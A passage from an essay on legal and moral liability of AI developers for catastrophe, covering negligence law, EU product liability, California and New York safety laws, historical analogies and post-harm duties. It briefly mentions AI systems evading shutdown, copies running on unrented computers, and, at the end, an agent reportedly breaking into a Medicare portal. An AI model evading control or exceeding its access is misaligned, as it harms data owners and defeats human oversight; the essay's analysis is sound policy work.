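Survivors have the burden of proof, so the developer wins if the jury finds both sides equally convincing. The survivors have to show that, more likely than not, a competent developer would have seen enough risk to take the precaution. They can show this even if a catastrophe was unlikely. Jurors would also know that the catastrophe had happened, and people tend to overestimate how foreseeable a disaster was once they know about it.

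English law is more lenient when professionals disagree. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor hadn't given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, and the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. If a court applied the same test to AI, a developer could call Yann LeCun and other sceptics as witnesses.

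Evidence from experts who doubt catastrophic risk might help a developer less than she hoped. The test is whether responsible experts would accept what she did, and an expert who thinks catastrophe very unlikely may still think it careless to release a system without monitoring it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, count on monitoring and limited permissions to keep systems under control, so a developer who used neither could hardly cite their views in her defence.

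### Causation

Survivors must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* would have received the forecast if they had carried working radios. If an AI system would have broken through every control available at the time, omitting one didn't cause the deaths, though releasing the system may have.

If C argued that a proper inquiry would have changed nothing, survivors could respond by running the tests she skipped. If the system evaded shutdown in those tests, a jury could conclude that a competent developer would have stopped the release.

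Several companies and users may also have contributed to a catastrophe. In *Carroll Towing*, the court divided the cost of the sinking equally between the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug. In *Borel*, nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, and the court made the six manufacturers share liability.

An AI system may pursue a user's harmless request by means that neither the user nor the developer chose. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this independence can shield the people responsible. They propose that courts examine how the system pursues its goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has, to trace the harm back to people's decisions. Under that approach, a developer who gave her agents broad permissions and weak safeguards couldn't blame the agents for the resulting harm.

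### The European defence for undiscoverable risks

In the European Union, victims of a defective product don't have to prove negligence. Under a 1985 directive, the producer pays for the damage unless it has one of a few defences. One of them, the development risks defence, applies if scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on sale wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

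The European Commission complained that Britain had made this defence too easy to use. Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect", which the Commission thought turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because the Commission hadn't shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But the Court also explained that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anywhere, not on the habits of one industry or on what a particular producer knew, so a producer's sincere ignorance is irrelevant.

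Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had said that even one isolated scientific opinion that a product might be dangerous made the risk foreseeable, provided that producers could have found it, since lone opinions sometimes turn out to be right. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* describes how he contrasted an American study in an international journal with research from Manchuria published locally in Chinese, which a European producer could fairly miss.

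The European Court of Justice didn't repeat his remark about isolated opinions, but it agreed that the knowledge must have been accessible. BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a case note from a British legal institute, notes that the Court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means. This hardly matters for AI, because warnings of catastrophe are neither isolated nor obscure, and the heads of leading AI companies have repeated them in English.

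A developer might argue that everyone knew about the general worry but nobody could have found the dangerous flaw in her system. An English judge considered a similar argument in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Blood specialists had known since at least the 1970s that between 1 and 3 per cent of British blood carried the infection, but at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge ruled for the patients, holding that this defence doesn't cover a known risk even if nobody can tell which products are affected. If courts treated AI the same way, a developer who knew that some systems hide dangerous tendencies couldn't defend herself by showing that she had no way to detect them in her own.

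*Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* calls the defence one of the most problematic parts of adapting product law to AI. The EU has kept it in Directive 2024/2853, which expressly covers software, including AI systems. The directive replaces the 1985 law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer who keeps control of her system after release, for example by updating it, may have to take account of knowledge that emerges later. Member states can still allow the defence or, for certain products, exclude it. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must prove the product was defective, but judges can presume this in some cases, for instance if the company refuses to disclose evidence.

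### Laws that require risk assessment

Lawsuits come after the harm, but several recent laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risk beforehand, whether or not they believe in it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, which the law presumes it has if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 helps companies show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control. A chief executive who doesn't believe loss of control could happen can decline to sign, but her company must then show in another way that it has met its duties. Following the code doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by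 victims.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model escaping its developer's control, if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were both made in good faith and reasonable. A company whose leaders sincerely deny the danger could therefore break the law if their denial was unreasonable.

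New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, including a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue, and neither makes a company that complies immune from an ordinary negligence claim. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

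These laws make a developer's private belief less important, but not irrelevant. A developer who doesn't believe in the risk can still carry out the required assessment badly or interpret every result in her own favour, but she then leaves a written record that survivors can compare with what a competent developer would have concluded. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. If a company ignored its own published plan, that would be strong evidence against it.

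### What liability cannot do

Even a successful claim may leave most victims without compensation. At $10 million a life, damages for eight million deaths would be about 15 times Nvidia's market value, and most AI companies are worth far less than Nvidia.

Since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, a company worth $50 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe as a $50 billion one. The $100 million control would be financially worth buying only if the probability of catastrophe was above 0.2 per cent, twice the threshold under Hand's formula for a $100 billion catastrophe. For an $80 trillion catastrophe, the company's threshold would still be 0.2 per cent, while the formula's would be about one in 800,000.

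Insurance can fill only part of the gap. In a study for the European Commission, Fondazione Rosselli found that insurers couldn't cover undiscoverable risks in the areas where those risks mattered most. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to what the industry can insure. Kierans and colleagues point out that this gets money to victims quickly but doesn't limit the damage.

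After extinction, nobody would be left to sue the developer. A developer who thought only about lawsuits would therefore have more reason to prevent an accident that killed a thousand people than one that killed everyone. Laws that require precautions before release don't depend on survivors, but they work only if officials enforce them in time.

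## Sincere insiders who dismissed the dangers of earlier technologies

Nobody has yet had to judge an AI developer after a catastrophe, so this section compares four cases in which people judged insiders who dismissed the dangers of earlier technologies. The insiders were wrong in three cases and right in the fourth.

| | OceanGate's submersible | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Igniting the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
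| What insiders believed | The hull was sound, and sensors would warn of trouble | Lead in exhaust fumes was harmless | The threat to the ozone layer was speculation | An atomic bomb couldn't set the air alight |
| Who warned them | Submersible experts and their own staff | Scientists outside the industry | Two chemists, in 1974 | Physicists on the project itself |
| How they inquired | Tested too little and misread their data | Paid for nearly all the research | Waited for someone to measure a loss of ozone | Calculated the risk on pessimistic assumptions |
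| Who gained | The founder and his investors | Car, oil and chemical companies | DuPont and other manufacturers | The American war effort |
| Later verdict | Negligent | Wrong, at great cost to public health | Wrong and slow, but willing to reverse | Right |

### Stockton Rush and the *Titan*

Stockton Rush founded OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that no outside body had certified. On 18 June 2023, *Titan* imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing Rush and the four people with him.

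The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes years of warnings. At a Marine Technology Society meeting in 2017, several experts doubted that carbon fibre could withstand such depths. A letter drafted the next year warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The society never formally sent it, but Rush saw a draft and rang to complain. During a test dive in April 2019, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking, told Rush where in the hull it came from, and warned that a crack could spread. Rush kept diving to collect more data. His director of engineering refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* expedition, and in May an inspection found a large crack. OceanGate fired the director soon afterwards and used the hull for at least one more crewed dive before retiring it.

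For the second hull, Rush relied on sensors that recorded noise and strain. He said that if the hull began making noises after a quiet period, the sensors would give ample warning. He had therefore stated in advance what would change his mind, as a careful disbeliever should. The hull went quiet in 2021 and grew noisy again in 2022. After a dive that July, the strain readings shifted too. OceanGate plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the shift, but Rush did not change his mind even though the increase in noise was obvious from the company's own dive log.

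The Coast Guard says that OceanGate failed to review the readings, misunderstood them, or wilfully ignored them. The investigators did not determine which, though the three would carry very different degrees of blame. They concluded that financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence had kept Rush diving. By 2023 he was lending the company his own money to keep it going. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also criticises OceanGate's engineering and its analysis of the sensor data.

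Rush probably believed his submersible was safe, much as the bankers who bought houses before the 2008 crash believed in the housing market. But according to the Coast Guard, he claimed safety margins he hadn't established and exaggerated the number of test dives. A person can sincerely believe something and still lie about the evidence for it. By lying, Rush wronged his passengers, who could not properly consent to a risk he had misdescribed.

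The investigators concluded that Rush had "exhibited negligence" that contributed to four deaths. No court ruled on his guilt. If he had survived, the investigators would have recommended referring the case to the Department of Justice, which would have decided whether to prosecute him under the "seaman's manslaughter" statute.

As the Coast Guard explains that statute, a ship's master can be guilty through negligence, but a company executive must have knowingly and wilfully allowed the unsafe conditions. Rush was both master and executive. His sincerity would have been little help to him as the pilot, but it might have protected him if he had stayed ashore and sent someone else. The head of an AI company is more like an executive who stays ashore.

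### Thomas Midgley, Robert Kehoe and leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Kovarik writes in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that the industry ignored early warnings and falsely claimed there was no alternative. In 1923 Midgley took time off to recover from the effects of lead on his lungs. The next year, accidents at refineries left workers dying violently insane. That October, Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and breathed its vapour to show that it was safe.

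Like Rush, Midgley risked his own health. But a brief demonstration couldn't show what years of exposure would do, and he already had personal evidence that the additive could hurt people.

The director of research at his employer, General Motors, went further, saying there was "no danger of acquiring lead poisoning even through prolonged exposure" to the exhaust, according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies. The fuel had gone on sale only in 1923, so nobody could yet have studied prolonged exposure.

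Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom the leaded petrol industry hired to protect its workers, became its main scientific defender. In 1925 he laid down a rule that sharply distinguished conjecture from hard facts about harm and counted only the facts. In practice, critics had to prove that leaded petrol was hurting people before the industry had to act. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) says the rule led to a system of voluntary self-regulation.

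Chronic lead poisoning takes years to appear, so Kehoe's demand for data, which sounds like ordinary scientific caution, meant that the public had to breathe the lead first. The industry also paid for almost all the research on leaded petrol, and most of the money went to Kehoe, so he had most of the means to produce the proof he demanded.

Kehoe thought that some lead in the human body was normal and that small amounts were harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this. According to Caltech, where he worked, Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. If he was right, ordinary people's lead levels were not natural, and comparing petrol workers with them couldn't show that either group was safe.

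Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the lead industry's designated spokesman, but Kehoe may well have been sincere. Unlike developer C, he didn't neglect the question of whether his product was harmful, since he studied it for decades. His mistake was to treat the lack of proof of harm as a reason for confidence when hardly any independent researchers were able to look for it. A developer can similarly do a great deal of research and still fall short of due care.

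### DuPont and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. CFCs replaced gases that could poison a family if the refrigerator leaked. Nobody then had any reason to suspect that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and Midgley died 30 years before anyone did. He deserves some blame for leaded petrol, but none for the damage to the ozone layer.

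DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, could no longer use this excuse after 1974, when the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that the chemicals were destroying ozone. According to Multinational Monitor, a DuPont vice president told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative". He was partly right, because nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

In June 1975, DuPont advertised that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory that chlorofluorocarbons deplete the ozone layer "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, reports both statements. If the chairman believed what he said, he was unlikely to look very hard for evidence that the theory was right.

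The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reports that organisers of professional meetings sometimes invited Rowland to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation because of his warning. It also describes a March 1988 NASA report, which found that ozone above the United States had fallen by 2.3 per cent between 1969 and 1987, with winter losses of up to 6.2 per cent.

Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company gave no timetable, and its new chairman called NASA's findings "important new information" (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). DuPont was arguably keeping its promise. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give the less flattering explanation that CFCs were becoming less profitable and international regulation offered DuPont a more profitable market in substitutes. Both explanations may be right, and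 neither shows that DuPont's earlier doubts were insincere.

The promise let DuPont decide for itself which evidence was reputable, and in 1979 the company was still objecting that nobody had detected any ozone depletion. By the time anyone could detect it, CFCs that would last for decades were already in the air. A developer who promises to stop if her systems prove dangerous should therefore choose a sign that would appear before the harm, and let someone else judge whether it has appeared.

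### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough, it could spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The remark is usually attributed to Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project.

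Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, explains why the reaction wouldn't spread. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the physics was uncertain, the three men deliberately chose the assumption that made the reaction more likely to spread. For instance, they assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could release.

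Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. That is uncomfortably close to 1, but heating enough air to such a temperature would have taken about a thousand tonnes of bomb material, burned with perfect efficiency. A very large fireball would also have lost energy as electrons scattered light, an effect Compton had discovered.

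"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later sounded more confident. In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user called undefined314, he said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest".

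LA-602 is dated 1946, a year after the first test, so people at the test had to rely on earlier calculations. The scientists also had a strong wartime motive to find that the bomb was safe to build. Their policy of exaggerating the danger was a sensible defence against that motive, since a biased guess would have had to overcome assumptions chosen to make the bomb look dangerous. They did much worse on consent, because nobody asked the rest of humanity whether it accepted the risk. The work was also secret, so hardly anyone outside could check it.

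A careful calculation can still be wrong, as the same laboratory's prediction for the Castle Bravo test later was.

### A false alarm about genetic engineering

Like the fear of igniting the atmosphere, early fears about genetic engineering were a false alarm, but insiders addressed them publicly rather than privately. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on safeguards. American officials issued strict rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, and the feared epidemics never occurred.

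A biologist who called the danger imaginary in 1974 was therefore roughly right. But if she dismissed it because she found the pause annoying, and never looked into the question, she was right by luck. The scientists who paused were wrong about the danger, but they acted reasonably given what they knew, and the delay was fairly short.

These examples can't show how often confident insiders are wrong. Historians write about disasters and famous scares, while people mostly forget the feared products that turned out to be harmless. Finding the rate would require a list of every technology that insiders called safe despite warnings, including the dull ones. The examples are more useful for showing how a good inquiry differs from a bad one.

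### What hindsight does to people's judgement

A disaster makes the warnings that came before it look clearer than they were. In a classic experiment, students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. *Hindsight bias* explains that four of the five groups had each been told that a different outcome was the real one, and the fifth had been told nothing. The students were supposed to say what they would have predicted without knowing the outcome.

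Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, found that being told an outcome made it seem more likely, whether or not the report was true, and that people were largely unaware of this effect. Participants who weren't told how a conflict ended gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the paper. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed.

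Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris might jam under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone to raise the bridge and prevent this. A flood would cost $1 million, so under Learned Hand's formula the precaution was worthwhile if the annual chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

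Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before anything had happened, and the rest heard it at a trial after a flood in the bridge's first winter.

| When students judged | Said the city should employ, or should have employed, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

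Most people judging afterwards condemned a decision that three quarters of those judging beforehand would have made. The judge warned jurors about hindsight and told them to imagine how things could have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, people had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred, so telling jurors to imagine one may not be enough.

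The students judged alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that people judging beforehand may be the biased ones, because they find it hard to take seriously something that has never happened. But the evidence here seems to favour the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and had never reached the height of the new bridge. A flood would usually also have required something to jam under the bridge.

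### Judging the inquiry apart from the outcome

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a disaster seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which makes people assume that whoever caused it was careless. To avoid both, someone judging a developer should first reconstruct all the evidence available on the day of the release, including reassuring results and warnings that later proved false. They should then ask whether the developer's inquiry would have been good enough if nothing had gone wrong.

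Ideally, investigators would give the file to experts who don't know the outcome. That will be impossible after a famous catastrophe, but they can use judgements that people made beforehand. Rush looks careless by this test, because submersible experts criticised his methods five years before anyone died. DuPont was entitled to ask for better evidence in 1974, though its chairman had no good grounds for calling the theory nonsense. Kehoe's rule was already bad in 1925, because anyone could have pointed out that slow poisoning takes time to show. The Los Alamos physicists pass the test, and their inquiry would still have been careful if some unknown reaction had proved them wrong.

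But *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be evidence about its original probability or the quality of a decision. Suppose that, before a system's release, jurors would have thought its chance of causing a catastrophe was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 1 in a million. If a catastrophe then happens, 1 per cent becomes 10,000 times as likely as 1 in a million. The jurors can reasonably conclude that the system was dangerous all along, but not that the developer should have known this, because she had to decide without the evidence that the catastrophe gave them.

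### Moral luck

Imagine two developers who skip the same safety tests for the same bad reasons and release similar systems. One system contributes to a million deaths, and the other never hurts anyone. Most people would blame the first developer far more, although the only difference between the two was outside their control. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this *moral luck*. This is puzzling because people also tend to think nobody deserves blame for what they can't control.

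Clifford, who thought the shipowner no less guilty if his ship survived, would blame both developers equally. Someone who agrees with him can still explain why people tend to blame the developer who causes harm more. People usually learn about carelessness only when it causes harm, and they are angrier when they are grieving. Others think results do affect blame, because killing people is worse than risking their lives.

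As a compromise, Zimmerman proposes that the two developers are equally to blame, but that the unlucky one is to blame for more things, since she must answer for the deaths as well as the skipped tests. This seems about right, because it lets survivors hold her responsible for their losses without pretending that the lucky developer was any more careful. The unlucky one may also feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the special regret of having caused the harm oneself.

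A clean record can also mislead, because it may be due to luck. If 100 developers each carelessly released a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, about 99 of them would cause none and would seem to have been right. If Rush had retired *Titan* after the 2022 season, he might now be famous for ignoring the doubters and reaching the *Titanic*, but he would have been just as reckless or negligent up to that point. A society that judges developers only after seeing the results will overlook most of the careless ones.

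### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI companies control much of the evidence about their systems, as the lead industry did about its additive. Outsiders may be worse off now, because Patterson could collect and measure lead without the industry's permission, while outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer grants access. A company that asks critics to prove its system is dangerous while refusing them access is applying Kehoe's rule.

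OceanGate's sensors recorded signs of damage a year before the implosion, but nobody who understood the data had the power to stop the dives. Monitoring will be just as useless to an AI company if nobody reads the logs properly, or if the person who does can't delay a release.

These earlier insiders could get clearer answers from the physical sciences than AI developers can. Engineers could test a hull in a pressure tank, chemists could measure lead and ozone, and the physicists at Los Alamos could compare the energy gained with the energy lost. AI developers have no comparable theory, so an honest mistake is easier to excuse, but certainty is also harder to defend. Even the Los Alamos physicists, who had such a theory, asked for more work.

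Lead and CFCs did their damage slowly enough for people to notice and change course, and the ozone layer has begun to heal. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case, asks why DuPont didn't act in the early 1970s, when it could have used much the same tools as in 1988. DuPont had a second chance, and AI developers might too if AI causes harm gradually, but a sudden loss of control might leave them no time to change their minds.

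## What excused developers still owe after harm

Suppose developer B has a complete excuse. He studied the danger, argued with his critics, tested his assumptions and added the cheap controls that he left out in the original story. His system still contributed to a catastrophe that killed many people. Nobody can fairly blame him for releasing it, but it would be strange if he felt only as sorry for the victims as everyone else did and then went back to work on his next model.

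### The lorry driver's regret

Bernard Williams explained agent-regret by imagining a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a passenger in the cab, although neither did anything wrong. The driver's friends will rightly tell him it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly.

The lorry driver may also want to do something for the child's family. Williams suggested asking whether the driver would stop worrying if he knew an insurance company had paid them. He probably wouldn't, though someone who had accidentally dented a parked car probably would.

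B is in a similar position, on a much larger scale. But feeling terrible doesn't show that he owes anyone anything, because people sometimes feel guilty for no good reason.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, changes the example so that the driver is slightly at fault for putting off a brake check. After killing the child, he reflects that he is no worse than thousands of equally careless drivers. Wolf thinks he may be right, but that his detachment would appall most people. In her view, he lacks an unnamed virtue, the willingness to answer for what one's actions cause, even beyond one's fault.

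Wolf thinks this virtue also applies to people who aren't at fault. If you break someone's vase, she would expect you to offer to pay for it even if it was unclear whether you had been careless. If a bystander offered to pay, the owner might be grateful but slightly puzzled. Wolf values this virtue because it is a kind of generosity, and because she thinks it is unhealthy for people to see only their intentions, and not their effects on the world, as really part of them.

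However, survivors can't usually demand generosity. David Enoch goes further and argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) that people can have a moral duty to take responsibility for things they aren't responsible for. A person can take responsibility for what her young children do, or for consequences of her own actions that she didn't control, and she becomes responsible by doing so. This is a bit like making a promise, which creates a new obligation. She can't take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it has too little to do with her.

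If Enoch is right, B isn't responsible for the deaths until he takes responsibility for them, but he would be wrong to refuse. If he did refuse, survivors could blame him for that but not for the release.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, applies a similar idea to people who build computer systems. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap. People expect the parents, but not a stranger at the next table, to apologise and help clean up, even though the parents didn't do it. Goetze calls the parents' position *moral entanglement*, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when a system is ready.

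Goetze thinks the duty is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. This is an odd test for developers, because B would owe less if he thought of AI as just a job. His influence over the system seems a better measure.

Goetze also assumes that computing professionals aren't to blame for the harm their systems do. That is true of B in this version of his story, but it is too lenient toward C, who dropped her doubts during a funding round. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that sometimes nobody is to blame for such harms, but that in other cases people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators can be indirectly to blame.

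*Moral Entanglement*, an earlier paper by Goetze, distinguishes three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. B wasn't at fault and shouldn't say he was, but he can say "my system did this, and I will help to put it right", and then help.

### The view that B owes only what anyone would

Someone might reply that if B did nothing wrong, he has only the same duty to help as everyone else. The catastrophe was terrible luck for him as well as for the victims, and it seems arbitrary to give him an extra duty because of it.

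Even on this view, B would have a lot to do, because people who are better able to help usually have a greater duty to help, and B may be one of the few people who can switch the system off or explain its logs. The two sides disagree mainly about money. Suppose a billionaire who made her fortune in shipping could pay for the survivors' medical care as easily as B could. If B has only the general duty to help, he has no greater duty to pay for that care than she does.

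Most people would probably ask B first. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues report four studies of how people assign responsibility for accidents between strangers. In some situations, a substantial percentage of people held someone liable who hadn't been negligent. This doesn't prove they were right, but it suggests that the idea of liability without fault doesn't come only from lawyers.

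### *Vincent v. Lake Erie* and who should bear the loss

The best-known American case about paying for harm without being at fault is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the ship's owner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the expense of the dock.

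This case fits developer D, who knowingly took a 1 per cent risk, better than it fits B. The crew deliberately held the ship where it could damage the dock. The court said the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. B didn't knowingly endanger anyone else to benefit his company.

Showing that B should pay requires a broader argument for strict liability, that whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear its losses. For example, American companies that blast rock generally have to pay for the damage they do to nearby houses, however careful they were. B might object that a blasting company at least knows that explosives are dangerous. But if his system had been ten times as profitable as he expected, he would have kept the extra money, so it seems fair that he should also bear losses he didn't foresee.

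The argument is less simple if society shared the benefit. Suppose B's system produced $1 trillion in benefits before the catastrophe, and his company kept $100 billion of that. The catastrophe then did $500 billion of damage. If everyone who gained should pay in proportion to their gain, the company owes $50 billion, and its customers and the wider public owe the other $450 billion.

This argument has some merit. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose, so the many people who benefit share the cost. But some victims of an AI catastrophe may never have used the system, and the public didn't decide to release it. Shared benefits are a reason to spread the cost widely, but not to leave it with the victims. If B's company has to pay, it can spread the cost by raising its prices, but only if it does so before the catastrophe.

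B couldn't personally pay for a large disaster, but in one version of his story he owned a tenth of the company, and he should at least give up what he made from the system. This wouldn't be a punishment, since he could give up the money without anyone thinking he had done wrong.

### What B should do when the harm begins

According to *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* on the Blog of the APA, when a business causes harm it couldn't have foreseen, its responsibility "shifts into duties of response", including rapid repairs, openness and fair compensation.

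B should first stop the system or limit what it can do. Switching it off will usually be best, but if hospitals depend on it, B might save more lives by first cutting off its access to everything except the hospitals.

An excused developer should also warn everyone who can use the warning, including other developers with similar systems. American law recognises a similar duty. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors had learned that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair any car that came in, but it didn't tell the owners. When one owner's brakes failed, he took the car to a dealer. A mechanic there forgot about the brakes and drove the car into a colleague, who lost a leg. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that discovers a life-threatening hidden defect shortly after selling a product must promptly warn people.

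Many American states now recognise some *post-sale duty to warn*. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so. That depends on four things:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- whether it can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume that they don't know about the risk;
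- whether it can reach them, and they can act on what it tells them;
- whether the risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can easily contact its customers, but one that has published its model for anyone to download may not know who has a copy, so it would have to warn the public. American courts haven't settled whether AI software always counts as a product, but B's moral duty to warn doesn't depend on that.

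B should keep his logs, test results and emails and give them to investigators, even if they make him look foolish. His lawyers may tell him to say as little as possible. Federal courts don't allow people to use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so B can repair the system without giving survivors that argument. The old records don't have that protection, but investigators may need them to prevent another disaster, which matters more than B's position in a lawsuit.

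An excused developer should also explain to investigators how he went wrong. They can read his safety argument, but he may be able to tell them which step he was least sure of, or which critic nearly changed his mind.

An excused developer should also correct his view in public. Other developers may have relied on his argument that there was no danger, and some may be about to release their own systems. If he said the risk was zero, he should say he was wrong and identify the mistake if he can. He doesn't have to say the catastrophe was likely all along.

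### Why the excuse expires

B's disbelief excuses what he did on the evidence he had at the time. If he released the system in March and received a serious warning in May, leaving it running after that is a new decision, and he has to justify it in light of the warning. He can't rely on the inquiry he carried out before the release, however good it was.

If B's own staff reported that copies of the system were running on computers that nobody at the company had rented, that would be a serious warning, unlike an anonymous email saying that AI is evil. B may suspect a false alarm, and he may be right, but he has to check. In the meantime, he should take precautions that he can easily reverse.

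In the earlier example, a week's delay led to 40,000 deaths because it held up medical progress. Suppose the report raises B's estimate of the chance that the system will kill everyone to 1 per cent, or 80 million expected deaths. A week's pause would then be worthwhile if it removed more than 1/2,000 of that risk.

If B sincerely concludes that the alarm was false, he may have a second excuse, but only if he took due care in reaching that conclusion too. If he ignores the report, he is in much the same position as C.

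### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's response to a breach in Australia shows how a company can fall short of its duties after it learns of a problem. The case did not involve disbelief in catastrophic risk, and the harm was minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released by the Australian government. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address provided for tip-offs from the public.

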